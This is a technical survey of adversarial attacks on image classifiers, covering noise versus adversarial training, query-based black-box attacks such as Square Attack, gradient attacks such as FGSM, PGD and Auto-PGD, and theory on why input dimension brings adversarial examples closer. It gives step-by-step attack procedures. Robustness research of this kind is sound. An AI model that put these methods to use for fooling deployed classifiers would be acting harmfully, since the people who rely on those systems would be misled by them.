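If random points differ so much from the worst ones, training on random noise should give little protection against an attack. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on MNIST in 2014, using their one-step gradient attack with a budget of 0.25.

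| Training | Error under attack |
|---|---|
| ordinary | 89.4% |
| with +ε or −ε added to each pixel at random | 86.2% |
| with noise drawn evenly between −ε and +ε | 90.4% |
| adversarial | 17.9% |

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" explains that zero-mean random noise has an average dot product of zero with any fixed direction. Adding this noise to a training image often has almost no effect on the loss and sometimes lowers it, so the network rarely sees a harder image than the original.

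*Probabilistically Robust Learning (2022)* contains a similar comparison for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Its random-noise column is the average accuracy over 100 random points in the ball around each test image.

| Training | Clean | Random noise | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 94.38% | 91.31% | 1.25% |
| with random noise | 94.21% | 91.15% | 1.08% |
| adversarial, with PGD | 84.38% | 84.15% | 47.07% |

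The ordinary network correctly labels about nine out of ten random points, yet almost every image has an adversarial example in its ball. An evaluator who tested only random points would consider this network more robust than the adversarially trained one.

Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to random noise. In these results, noise lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, compared with 3 points for the ordinary network. The ordinary network was still more accurate on noisy images because its clean accuracy was higher. But under a stricter test, which counts an image only if the network is right on at least 99% of the random points around it, the adversarially trained network scored 82.3% and the ordinary one 79.2%.

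*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared training methods across 229 models and seven datasets. Adversarial training generally improved robustness to random noise as well as to attacks. Training aimed at random noise did not bring comparable robustness to attacks, but it preserved more clean accuracy, which may matter more for a system that faces noise but no attacker.

### Estimating how rare adversarial examples are

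Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, estimate what share of a ball is adversarial, even when the share is far too small for ordinary sampling. Their method starts with random points and keeps the highest-scoring tenth, where a score above zero means a wrong label. It copies these points to restore the original number, then moves each copy at random without letting its score fall below the cut-off, and repeats the process. If the scores reach zero after 20 rounds, the adversarial share is about 10^-20.

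Researchers first tested the new method on a network with only six inputs that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. The network was already known to violate 172 of 500 safety properties. Ordinary sampling with ten billion points found no violation for eight of the 172. The new method found violations of all of them, typically in about three seconds each, compared with three minutes for ordinary sampling. Random sampling can therefore fail even in six dimensions if the violations are rare enough.

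In their MNIST tests, Webb and colleagues treated any share below e^-250, or about 10^-109, as zero. The linear calculation suggests that this cut-off is too high to be safe. On CIFAR-10, the points that achieve at least 60% of the best gain make up less than 10^-152 of the ball. If an attack needs that much gain, the method would report that the ball holds no adversarial examples, although a single step in the direction of the gradient's signs would find one. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may miss such examples and may be better suited to errors that arise by chance than to a capable attacker.

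### Estimating the gradient from queries

A black-box attacker who can see the model's scores can use them to estimate the gradient instead of sampling blindly. The direct approach is to query the model twice, once with one pixel value raised slightly and once with it lowered slightly. The difference between the two scores, divided by the distance between the two pixel values, estimates one entry of the gradient. Estimating the whole gradient takes 2d queries for an image with d pixel values, which is 6,144 for a CIFAR-10 image and about half a million for the 299 by 299 images that Inception v3 takes. An attack with many steps has to repeat these queries at each step.

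Estimating the gradient from random directions takes fewer queries. The NES attack queries the model a short distance forwards and backwards along each of n random directions. It multiplies each direction by the difference between the two scores and averages the results. Each direction is nearly perpendicular to the gradient, but the weights tilt the average slightly towards it.

In the linear model, when n is much smaller than d, a step to the corner that matches the signs of this estimate gains about √(2n/π) standard deviations. With 100 directions, or 200 queries, the gain is about 8, compared with about 2.7 for the best of 200 random corners. The attacker can make further progress by repeating the estimate at the new point.

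A method called Bandits saves more queries by reusing earlier estimates and assuming that neighbouring pixels have similar gradients.

### Searching the corners

Another approach searches the corners directly, without using the gradient. Moon, An and Song (2019), in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, noticed that white-box PGD attacks left most pixel values at the edge of their allowed range. A linear score also has its maximum at a corner. They therefore let each pixel value change only by +ε or −ε and looked for the best combination.

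There are still too many combinations to try, so their attack begins with large blocks. On CIFAR-10, it divides each colour channel into squares of 4 by 4 pixels, which leaves 192 signs to choose instead of 3,072. It switches a block's sign if that raises the loss, then splits every block into four and repeats the process. To save queries, it records how much each switch would have raised the loss when last tested and tries the switches with the largest gains first.

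If the benefit of each switch always shrank as the attack made more switches, this kind of search would be guaranteed to reach at least a third of the best possible value. Moon and colleagues give a counterexample in which the loss doesn't behave this way, but the search worked well in practice.

The CIFAR-10 network in their comparison was an adversarially trained model from Mądry's group, attacked with a budget of 8/255 and a limit of 20,000 queries per image. The ImageNet network was an ordinary Inception v3, attacked with a budget of 0.05 (nearly 13 byte steps) and a limit of 10,000 queries per image.

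| Attack | CIFAR-10: success | Average queries | ImageNet: success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 29.5% | 2,872 | 80.3% | 1,660 |
| Bandits | 38.6% | 1,877 | 94.9% | 1,030 |
| corner search | 48.0% | 1,261 | 98.5% | 722 |
| white-box PGD | 47.2% | 20 gradient steps | 99.9% | 20 gradient steps |

The corner search did about as well as PGD, but it used hundreds of queries where PGD needed 20 gradients. The difference was larger at smaller radii. At a radius of 0.01 on ImageNet, PGD still succeeded on 99.5% of images, while the corner search succeeded on 81.3% and took 2,141 queries on average. An attacker who sees only the predicted label has even less information, and Moon and colleagues note that such attacks typically need up to a million queries per image.

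### Square Attack

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) showed that an even simpler search could use fewer queries. The attack tries a random change, queries the model and keeps the change only if it brings the image closer to a wrong label. Unlike random sampling, it builds on changes that have already worked.

Square Attack starts with vertical stripes one pixel wide and shifts each stripe by +ε or −ε, chosen at random for each colour channel. At each step, it picks a square at a random position and sets the shift of every pixel in it to +ε or −ε, with one random sign per channel. The image therefore stays at a corner of the ball, except where pixel values are too close to black or white to shift by the full ε. On ImageNet, the squares begin at 5% of the image's area, about 50 by 50 pixels in a 224 by 224 image, and shrink on a fixed schedule.

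The attack uses squares because convolutional filters look at small square patches of an image, and for a given number of pixels, a square covers more whole patches than any other rectangle. To test this, Andriushchenko and colleagues varied the proposals against ResNet-50 at a budget of 0.05. Changing the same number of scattered pixels, each with its own sign, took 401 queries on average. Grouping those pixels into a square reduced the average to 153, and then using one sign per colour reduced it to 73. All three versions eventually fooled the network on every image.

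The table gives average queries on three ordinary ImageNet networks at the same budget. SignHunter is another method that searches the corners in blocks.

| Attack | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 957 | 727 | 394 |
| SignHunter | 471 | 129 | 95 |
| Square Attack | 197 | 73 | 31 |

On VGG-16, the median number of queries was one, so the random stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of the images. This is consistent with the calculation for random corners, which assumes an independent sign for every pixel value. If all the pixels in a stripe share a sign and their gradient entries also tend to have the same sign, their effects add up instead of cancelling. Random sampling can therefore succeed at a large perturbation budget if the attacker knows which patterns a network is sensitive to.

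Adversarially trained networks take far more queries. On the MNIST network from Mądry's group, Andriushchenko and colleagues ran Square Attack 50 times per image with up to 20,000 queries each time, or up to a million in total. This reduced accuracy to 88.25%, almost the same as the best white-box result at the time, 88.13%. On another robust MNIST network, trained with TRADES, the attack reduced accuracy to 92.58%, below the best white-box result of 93.33%. Croce and Hein later made Square Attack one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, partly because it still works when a model's gradients are misleading.

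## How gradient attacks move inside the ball

Black-box attacks such as Square Attack use many queries to find which way to move the pixel values. A white-box attacker gets the direction for every pixel value at once from the input gradient g, and must then turn g into a change that stays inside the ball.

### The fast gradient sign method

For a small change δ, the loss is approximately linear, so the best change is the same corner as for a linear score. L-infinity limits each pixel value separately, which lets the attacker maximise each product gᵢδᵢ on its own:

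δ = ε·sign(g), with a gain of ε‖g‖₁.

This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. Clipping the result to the valid pixel range still gives the best change under the linear approximation, because a pixel value too close to black or white to move by the full ε should move as far as it can.

FGSM is exact for logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes. The loss depends on the image only through a weighted sum of its pixel values, and FGSM shifts that sum further towards the wrong class than any other change in the ball. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. A budget of 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The attack added the same pattern to every 3 and its negative to every 7, and the pattern did not look like either digit.

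Other norms lead to different steps because a larger change to one pixel value leaves less room to change the others. In general, the largest gain under an Lp limit of ε is ε‖g‖q, where Lq is the dual norm of Lp, with 1/p + 1/q = 1. For p above 1, the change that achieves it has entries proportional to sign(gᵢ)·|gᵢ|^(q−1). The exponent is 1 for p = 2, so the change is proportional to the gradient, and 0 for L-infinity, so only the gradient's signs remain.

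| Limit on δ | Best change, ignoring the pixel range | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | every entry moves by ε | ε‖g‖₁ |
| L2 | εg/‖g‖₂ | ε‖g‖₂ |
| L1 | only the entry with the largest gradient moves, by ε | ε‖g‖∞ |

### A three-pixel example

Suppose an image has three pixels, the loss gradient is g = (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) and the L-infinity budget is 0.1. The sign step has a Euclidean length of about 0.173. An L2 step of the same length would increase the loss more to first order, but it changes the first pixel by more than 0.1 and has to be clipped.

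| Step | δ | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| sign step | (0.100, −0.100, 0.100) | 0.080 |
| L2 step of the same length | (0.158, −0.063, 0.032) | 0.095 |
| L2 step after clipping | (0.100, −0.063, 0.032) | 0.066 |

The clipped step gains less than the sign step because it leaves the second and third pixels short of their limits. The gap is smaller in a typical high-dimensional case. If the gradient entries look like draws from a zero-mean Gaussian, about a third of the entries of such an L2 step exceed the limit, and the clipped step gains about 86% as much as the sign step.

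If the gradient stayed the same, repeating the L2 step would also bring the attack to the same corner after four steps, because the first pixel would stay at its limit while the others moved to theirs.

The sign step discards the size of each gradient entry. In the example, it moves the third pixel as far as the first, although the loss is five times as sensitive to the first. This does not weaken the attack if the loss is linear, because every pixel should move to its limit anyway. If the loss is curved, the gradient changes as the image changes, and a gradient entry near zero needs only a small change to switch sign. The attack may then have moved that pixel the wrong way.

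### Projected gradient descent

One large step relies on the gradient at the original image, which poorly predicts how the loss changes farther away. Mądry and colleagues found that larger adversarial changes were less aligned with that gradient. Some pointed against it, so the linear approximation predicted that they would lower the loss.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) recomputes the gradient after each of many smaller steps. The name is slightly wrong, as *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* (2025) notes, because the attack climbs the loss instead of descending it. A careful version for the infinity-norm ball works as follows:

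1. Draw every δᵢ at random between −ε and ε, then clip x + δ to valid pixel values.
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss at x + δ.
3. Replace δ with δ + α·sign(g), where α is the step size.
4. Clip every δᵢ to the range from −ε to ε.
5. Clip every pixel value of x + δ to the range from 0 to 1.
6. Stop if the model mislabels x + δ. Otherwise, save δ if its loss is the highest so far.
7. Go back to line 2 until the steps run out, then return the saved δ.

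An evaluator can run the attack several times on the same image, and the random start makes each run follow a different path. Without the random start, every run would be identical.

Taking the sign also fixes the step length, which matters because gradients vary widely in size. With one loss based on cross-entropy, Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of about 2⁻²⁰ around the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. A step proportional to that gradient would be about half a million times longer at the end of the search than at the beginning.

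The two clipping lines give the same result in either order. Tao, Long and colleagues (2025) equate this clipping with the exact projection from optimisation theory, which gives the nearest allowed image (*Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*).

The attack should save the best point it has found, because a step can lower the loss. It should also check the predicted label after every step, because the loss is only a proxy for it. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) reports that, in attacks on small networks that classify pictures of clothing, the average loss followed similar curves for adversarially trained networks with substantially different robust accuracy. The step at which the label first changed separated those networks more clearly.

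An attack found this way may contain fractional byte values, which an 8-bit file can't store. Rounding each pixel value to the nearest byte keeps the image in the ball if ε is a whole number of byte steps, but it can undo a very small attack. Carlini and Wagner repaired such cases by changing one pixel value at a time, which always worked in their experiments.

### Choosing the step size

A common step size is α = ε/4, which lets a pixel value cross the whole ball in eight steps. Durgule used it with 20 steps and three random starts, counting an image as robust only if all three runs failed. The loss levelled off before the last step, but that doesn't prove that the attack had found the worst point.

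An older version, iterative FGSM, starts at the original image and sets α = ε/T for an attack of T steps. It cannot leave the ball, so it needs no clipping to ε. But a pixel value reaches its limit only if its gradient entry keeps the same sign throughout. In a ten-step attack, a pixel value that moves up seven times and down three times ends only 0.4ε from its original value.

Several small steps make a much stronger attack than one large step. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, attacked four ImageNet networks with full access to each. FGSM, which takes one step, fooled them on 55% to 73% of images, while iterative FGSM, which takes several, fooled them on at least 98.6%.

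The difference also matters in adversarial training. Training against a one-step attack takes less computation, but *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) describes a common failure called catastrophic overfitting, in which the network stays robust to the one-step attack while its robustness to PGD collapses.

### Why a fixed step can loop

Suppose the loss is highest when a certain pixel value has changed by 0.6ε, regardless of the other pixel values. With α = ε/4, an attack that starts at the original image increases this change to 0.25ε, 0.5ε and then 0.75ε. The third step overshoots 0.6ε, so the gradient entry changes sign and the next step brings the change back to 0.5ε. The change then alternates between 0.5ε and 0.75ε for as long as the attack runs.

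An ordinary gradient step would shrink near the peak, where the gradient approaches zero. Tao and colleagues show the difference by writing sign(gᵢ) as gᵢ/|gᵢ|, which makes PGD ordinary gradient ascent with a separate step size of α/|gᵢ| for each pixel value. This step size grows as the gradient shrinks. *Error Feedback Fixes SignSGD and other Gradient Compression Schemes* (2019) gives simple convex examples, which have no misleading local optima, where sign-based descent still fails to converge.

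Tao and colleagues propose dividing by an average over past steps instead of by the current entry. In the simplest version, called AdaGrad, the divisor is the root mean square of all the gradient entries so far for that pixel value. If those entries were 0.5, 0.5 and now −0.1, the divisor is about 0.41, and the pixel value moves back by 0.24 of a step instead of a full one. Their method, AdaMI, provably converges at the best possible rate on convex problems. A neural network's loss isn't convex, so the proof doesn't guarantee that AdaMI finds the point with the highest loss in the ball.

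An attack with a fixed step size eventually repeats itself. If it starts at the original image with α = ε/4, every δᵢ stays on a grid of nine values from −ε to ε, or slightly more for pixels near black or white, so the attack can reach only a finite number of points. In plain PGD the next point depends only on the current one, so once the attack returns to an earlier point, it follows the same path again. A random start shifts the grid, but the number of points is still finite.

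This argument alone would be useless in practice, because a CIFAR-10 image has about 9^3072, or 10^2931, grid points. But attacks often loop much sooner, because most pixel values get stuck at their limits, where the gradient keeps pushing them outwards and clipping brings them back. A few other pixel values switch back and forth.

### Stopping when the attack repeats

In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) use these loops to save computation. Their program stores a short numerical fingerprint of every δ it visits. If a fingerprint recurs, the program abandons the image, because continuing would only repeat points that have already failed to fool the model. It also stops as soon as the label changes, a check they found missing from the PGD code in three popular attack libraries.

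The tests covered 12 robust models, with step size α = ε/4 and up to 1,000 steps per image. The measured robust accuracy was identical with and without early stopping.

| Dataset | Models | Reduction in PGD steps |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 5 | 42% to 92% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 46% to 96% |
| CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes | 4 | under 2% for two models, about 96% for the others |

The savings depend on how quickly a model's attacks begin to loop. On one CIFAR-100 model, the median failed attack stopped after 34 steps. On the two models with almost no savings, most failed attacks used all 1,000 steps. Successful attacks usually took three steps or fewer.

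Doldo and colleagues found loops only on the surface of the ball. Many had two points, but loops of four or more were common on the smaller CIFAR images. In one run on a CIFAR-10 network, a two-point loop began only after 845 steps.

Once an attack loops, that run will find nothing new, but a run from another starting point might still succeed. In a separate test with 500 steps per image, Doldo and colleagues restarted the attack from a random point whenever it looped. This lowered measured robust accuracy by at most 0.34 percentage points on the seven CIFAR models.

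### Carlini and Wagner's L-infinity attack

Gradient descent can also oscillate when an attacker looks for the smallest adversarial change instead of fixing ε in advance. Carlini and Wagner first tried to minimise

c·f(x + δ) + ‖δ‖∞,

where f falls to zero or below when the model gives the attacker's chosen label, and c sets the balance between the two terms. The results were very poor, because the norm term puts pressure only on the largest entry of δ.

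For example, suppose one entry is 0.5 and another is 0.499. The penalty pushes down only the first, while f may push both up. After one step, the second may be larger, so the penalty switches to it. The two entries can keep alternating without the norm getting much smaller. With thousands of pixel values near the maximum, progress is almost impossible.

Their remedy penalises every entry that exceeds a threshold τ:

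c·f(x + δ) + Σ max(|δᵢ| − τ, 0).

The penalty now applies to all the large entries at once. The threshold τ starts at 1. Whenever the attack brings every entry below τ, it multiplies τ by 0.9 and continues from the solution it just found. Reducing τ from 1 to 0.013 takes about 41 rounds. If the attack fails with a small value of c, it doubles c and tries again.

The table compares this attack with sign-based attacks that had to produce a randomly chosen wrong label. For the sign attacks, Carlini and Wagner searched for the smallest ε that worked. The sizes are averages over successful attacks only.

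| Attack | MNIST: success | Mean size | CIFAR-10: success | Mean size | ImageNet: success | Mean size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 42% | 0.26 | 51% | 0.029 | 2% | 0.064 |
| iterative FGSM | 100% | 0.19 | 100% | 0.014 | 99% | 0.010 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 100% | 0.16 | 100% | 0.013 | 100% | 0.006 |

Iterative FGSM came close on CIFAR-10 and was about ten times faster. It avoids the problem with the L-infinity penalty because the norm isn't in its objective. The ball limits where the attack can go, and each step only has to raise the loss.

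### Momentum

A plain PGD step depends only on the current gradient, so one unusual gradient can reverse the direction of many pixel values. Dong and colleagues add up the gradients from all the steps so far, giving older ones less weight, and take the sign of the total:

m ← μm + g/‖g‖₁, then δ ← δ + α·sign(m).

The number μ sets how much of the running total m to keep, and μ = 0 gives iterative FGSM. Dividing each gradient by its L1 norm stops the steps with the largest gradients from dominating the total. Suppose μ = 1 and the normalised entries for one pixel value over three successive steps are 0.5, 0.5 and −0.1. The total is then 0.9, so the third step moves the pixel value up, whereas plain PGD would move it down.

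Dong and colleagues' experiments mainly support momentum for attacks on models the attacker can't see. With full access to Inception v3, iterative FGSM already fooled it on every image, so momentum couldn't improve the result. When they tried the same images on another network, Inception v4, 22.8% of those made without momentum fooled it, compared with 48.8% of those made with momentum. FGSM's images transferred better than the plain iterative attack's, with 28.2% fooling Inception v4.

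Momentum can work badly with clipping, because clipping moves the point without adjusting the accumulated direction. For their L2 attack, Carlini and Wagner avoided clipping by writing each pixel value as ½(tanh w + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and optimising w instead. In their tests with the best objective functions, however, clipping worked about as well.

### Auto-PGD

Auto-PGD, which Croce and Hein introduced for AutoAttack, starts with long steps and shortens them when progress slows. Its only setting is the total number of steps.

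Each iteration first makes an ordinary sign step of size η and projects the result back onto the allowed set, which gives a point z. The attack then moves three quarters of the way from its current point to z, adds a quarter of its previous move, and projects again:

x_new = P(x_now + 0.75(z − x_now) + 0.25(x_now − x_previous)),

where P is the projection. The initial η is 2ε, the full width of the ball. A step that long carries every pixel value with a non-zero gradient to one of its limits, so early in the search z is usually a corner.

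At fixed checkpoints, the attack halves η if either of two conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The attack did not halve η at the last checkpoint, and the best loss has not improved since then.

After halving η, the attack returns to the best point it has found. The checkpoints get closer together as the search goes on. In a 100-step attack, they come after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 steps.

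The first condition catches a two-point loop, because only half the steps raise the loss. A four-point loop could pass the first condition by raising the loss on three of its four steps, which is exactly 75%, but the second condition would catch it because the best loss would stop improving. In the earlier one-pixel example, halving the step from 0.25ε to 0.125ε would let plain PGD get within 0.025ε of the peak, instead of 0.1ε.

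Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six fixed-step versions of PGD on 43 models trained for L-infinity robustness. The fixed-step versions used step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 or 2ε, each with and without momentum, and every attack had five runs of 100 iterations. With cross-entropy as the loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. The models' average robust accuracy was 54.00% under Auto-PGD and 54.84% under the best single fixed-step version, which used momentum and a step size of ε/4. The average gain over a well-chosen step size is therefore small, and the main advantage of Auto-PGD is that the evaluator doesn't have to find the right step size for each model.

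Doldo and colleagues dispute even this advantage. On five of seven CIFAR models, their fixed-step PGD produced a lower robust accuracy than Auto-PGD, sometimes by 11 percentage points. But their Auto-PGD figures look too high. For the CIFAR-10 model Carmon2019, they report 69.35% under Auto-PGD with five restarts and 62.02% under fixed-step PGD. Croce and Hein measured 61.74% on the same model with a single 100-step run of Auto-PGD. Extra restarts should make an attack stronger, so a difference in how Doldo and colleagues ran Auto-PGD probably explains much of the gap.

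## Why more input dimensions bring adversarial examples closer

More input dimensions help an attacker who has the gradient, even though they make random sampling of the ball ineffective. Each extra pixel value can be changed slightly, and a gradient attack can choose the sign of each change so that the effects add up.

### The linear argument

Goodfellow and colleagues made this argument for a single linear unit, which multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If the average absolute weight is m, a sign step of size ε raises the output by εmn. The L-infinity size of the input change is still ε, however many inputs there are. With ε = 8/255 and m = 0.01, the output rises by about 1 for a CIFAR-10 image and by about 47 for a 224 by 224 image.

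"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" calls this "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding a message in a picture. A linear unit responds to whatever pattern lines up best with its weights, even if other patterns in the picture are much stronger. A pattern too faint to see can therefore affect the unit's output more than the visible content does.

The linear argument does not depend on the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, which earlier explanations of adversarial examples relied on. Linear classifiers, such as the one that told 3s from 7s, are also easy to fool. Deep networks are more complicated, but engineers build them largely from nearly linear parts because those are easier to train.

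### How gradients grow with image size

εmn grows in proportion to n only if the average weight stays the same as the image gets larger. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that the average weight usually shrinks. Before training, developers normally draw each weight at random with a variance of 1/n, where n is the number of inputs, so that the output has the same typical size for any n. A typical weight then shrinks as 1/√n, and the effect of the attack grows as n/√n = √n. A 224 by 224 image has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so the attack's effect should be 7 times as large, not 49 times.

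For a whole network, an L-infinity attack raises the loss by about ε‖g‖₁, where g is the input gradient. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that ‖g‖₁ grows as √d in almost all standard feedforward networks of the time, nearly regardless of how the layers are arranged. The attack's effect would stay constant only if the average magnitude of the gradient's entries shrank as fast as 1/d.

The proof covers untrained networks and treats the loss as linear near the image. Training could remove the growth with the input dimension d, so the paper also reports experiments on trained networks. The dependence on d persisted after both ordinary and adversarial training. It weakened as the penalty on large gradients increased, and eventually disappeared. Continuing to train after the loss had reached its minimum could raise test accuracy slightly, but it made the gradients much larger.

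The experiments varied d by enlarging CIFAR-10 images, which adds pixels but no information. A classifier for the enlarged images could average each block of 7 by 7 pixels and pass the small image to the original network. An L-infinity change of ε moves each average by at most ε, so this classifier would be exactly as robust as the original. Extra dimensions therefore don't have to make a network less robust, but with ordinary training they tend to.

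Salvatore and colleagues object that the linear account does not easily explain why multi-step attacks work so much better than single-step ones. This is a fair objection to linearity as a complete explanation, but Simon-Gabriel and colleagues make the weaker claim that networks have at least this first-order vulnerability, and a curved loss can give an attacker more to exploit.

### Attacks confined to some of the dimensions

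Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, tested the adding-up argument by restricting the attacker to fewer dimensions. For each image, they drew a random subspace of the input space and let PGD change the image only within it. Some experiments limited PGD to a random subset of the pixel values, and others to combinations of random perpendicular directions. They attacked a small MNIST network, a CIFAR-10 network and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using 10,000 images for the ResNet-50.

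Plotting attack success against ε gave a different curve for each size of subspace. The curves nearly coincided when they plotted success against

ε · (dim V / dim X)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1 for an attack limited by the Lp norm.

For L-infinity, q = 1, so an attacker with half the dimensions needs twice the budget. For L2, q = 2, so the same attacker needs only √2 times the budget. An attacker with a hundredth of the dimensions needs 100 times the budget under L-infinity and 10 times under L2.

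The same rule holds for a linear classifier. If the attacker controls a random tenth of the pixel values, an L-infinity attack can change the classifier's score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights on those values, which is on average a tenth of the total. An L2 attack can change the score by ε times the square root of the sum of squared weights. That sum also falls to a tenth on average, so the attack keeps about 32% of its effect.

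Attack success dropped substantially only when the attacker controlled less than about 10% of the dimensions. This is consistent with the formula, because an undefended network often fails at a small fraction of the budgets tested, so an attacker who loses half the dimensions still has more than enough to succeed.

The rule fails for L1, where 1/q = 0 and the formula would make the number of dimensions irrelevant. The number still matters because the best L1 step changes only the pixel value with the largest gradient entry, and a small random subset of pixel values often leaves that one out.

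Godfrey and colleagues take their results as support for the linear explanation. The results strongly support the claim that an attack's effect adds up over dimensions, but give weaker support to the claim that larger images make networks more vulnerable, because the experiment kept the networks fixed and restricted attacks to subspaces of the input. A network trained on larger images has different weights, and the √d correction depends on how those weights shrink. The subspaces were also random, and an attacker who chose them carefully could do better.

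### Concentration of measure

Another explanation starts from the geometry of the input space and applies to any classifier, linear or not. On an ordinary sphere of radius 1, a hemisphere covers 50% of the surface, and adding every point within 0.05 of it raises the share to 52.5%. On a sphere of the same radius in 3,072 dimensions, the same margin raises the share to at least 98.6%. Any other set that covers half the surface expands at least as much. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure.

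If a classifier mislabels a large enough region, nearly every point is close to an error. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied this in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, using two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions with radii 1 and 1.3. The classifier had to identify which sphere a point was on.

"Adversarial Spheres" trained a network on 50 million points and found no errors on 20 million new ones. A gradient attack that moved only along the sphere still found errors, at an average L2 distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. The closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

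Gilmer and colleagues proved that the average distance to the nearest error on the inner sphere is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n, up to a constant factor. Here μ is the error rate, n is the dimension and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. At n = 500, the formula gives about 0.10 for an error rate of 1%. Reducing the error rate to one in ten million raises this only to about 0.23.

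The theorem assumes that the classifier makes some errors. A simpler network with quadratic units, trained on enough data, learned a perfect boundary and had no adversarial examples. When trained on a million points, the same network made no errors on 20 million test points, but its boundary was wrong in most directions and it had adversarial examples.

Real images are much less evenly spread than points on a sphere. Gilmer and colleagues constructed an artificial set that contained 1% of MNIST images but lay at an average L2 distance of 6.59 from the digits. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had its nearest errors only 1.3 away. The network's error rate therefore doesn't explain why its errors are so close, and they could be farther away without the network being more accurate. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) describes research that estimates how robust a classifier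 with a given error rate could be on a particular dataset.

### A theorem for perfect classifiers

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a result that doesn't require any errors on the original images. Their images fill the cube of all possible pixel values, from 0 to 1 in each dimension. The theorem makes two assumptions about a class:

- The classifier assigns the class to at most half of the cube.
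- The density of the class's images never exceeds some bound U, where U = 1 would mean images spread evenly over the whole cube.

Everything outside the class's region then occupies at least half of the cube, so a small expansion of that outside set covers nearly the whole cube. Only the images that the expansion misses are safe, and they make up a share of the class no larger than their volume multiplied by U.

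For L2 changes, the chance that a random image of the class is already misclassified or has an adversarial example within ε is at least

1 − U · exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

This version uses the corrected exponent from *The Role of Input Dimensionality* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026). For a class spread evenly over half the cube, U = 2, and a budget of ε = 1 puts at least 98.6% of its images at risk. In 3,072 dimensions, the cube's diagonal is about 55 long, so a distance of 1 is comparatively short.

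An L2 change of 0.5 is still large if the attacker applies all of it to one pixel. For example, if a classifier looks only at whether the first pixel value is above 0.5, that change can always switch its answer. An L-infinity change of 8/255 can switch it only if that value is already within 8/255 of 0.5, which is true of about 6% of uniformly distributed images. A theorem that covers every classifier therefore can't guarantee many adversarial examples at the customary L-infinity budgets. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is particularly weak for this norm.

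The assumption about density is a greater problem for real images. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so photographs occupy a tiny part of the cube and U is enormous. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples (2019)* adds that the argument requires most points in a high-dimensional region to lie near the region's edge. If natural images lie near the centre, it doesn't explain why small changes can alter their labels.

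Simon-Gabriel and colleagues object to blaming the data. They argue that pixels become more strongly correlated as resolution rises, so the images become less evenly spread, and that the extra detail should make them easier to classify. Shafahi and colleagues partly agree. They give an example of an image class whose robustness has no fundamental link to dimension, and conclude that the data distribution is the main cause of vulnerability.

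### When robustness is possible

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that if a classifier robust to L2 changes exists, at least one class must have nearly all its images in a set whose volume shrinks exponentially with the dimension. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call such a class localised, which avoids confusion with concentration of measure.

A robust classifier needs a margin around each safe image, and margins take up a lot of space in high dimensions. Increasing the radius of a ball by 1% in 3,072 dimensions multiplies its volume by about 19 trillion. The safe images can therefore fill only a tiny share of the space the classifier assigns to them.

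Localisation is necessary for robustness but does not guarantee it, because two classes could each occupy a tiny volume and still lie next to each other. Pal and colleagues also give a sufficient condition, which requires the classes to be well separated.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested whether real image classes are localised, using photographs of vegetable seeds (VegSeed) and food (Food-30), and AI-generated pictures labelled by the program that made them (ResynthDB). They drew a box around the images of each class, aligned with the directions in which those images varied, and wrote its volume as e^(−λn), where n is the number of pixel values. The whole cube has a volume of 1.

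| Dataset | Average λ at 32 by 32 | Average λ at 96 by 96 |
|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 | 2.91 |
| Food-30 | 0.82 | 2.27 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 2.70 |

At 32 by 32 pixels, a λ of 0.80 corresponds to a volume of about 10^-1067. The guarantee from Shafahi and colleagues would then apply only once the typical change reached about half the full pixel range. Attacks succeed with changes hundreds of times smaller, so the theorem can't explain why they work.

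These volumes are rough estimates. Measuring a box in so many dimensions takes more images than the datasets contain, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues made at least 30,000 per class by rotating, cropping, filtering and otherwise altering the originals. The true classes are probably more varied than these samples. Boxes around whole datasets also shrank as resolution increased, which suggests that much of the effect comes from the smoothness of images in general. But the volumes are so small that even very large errors would be unlikely to change the conclusion about the theorem.

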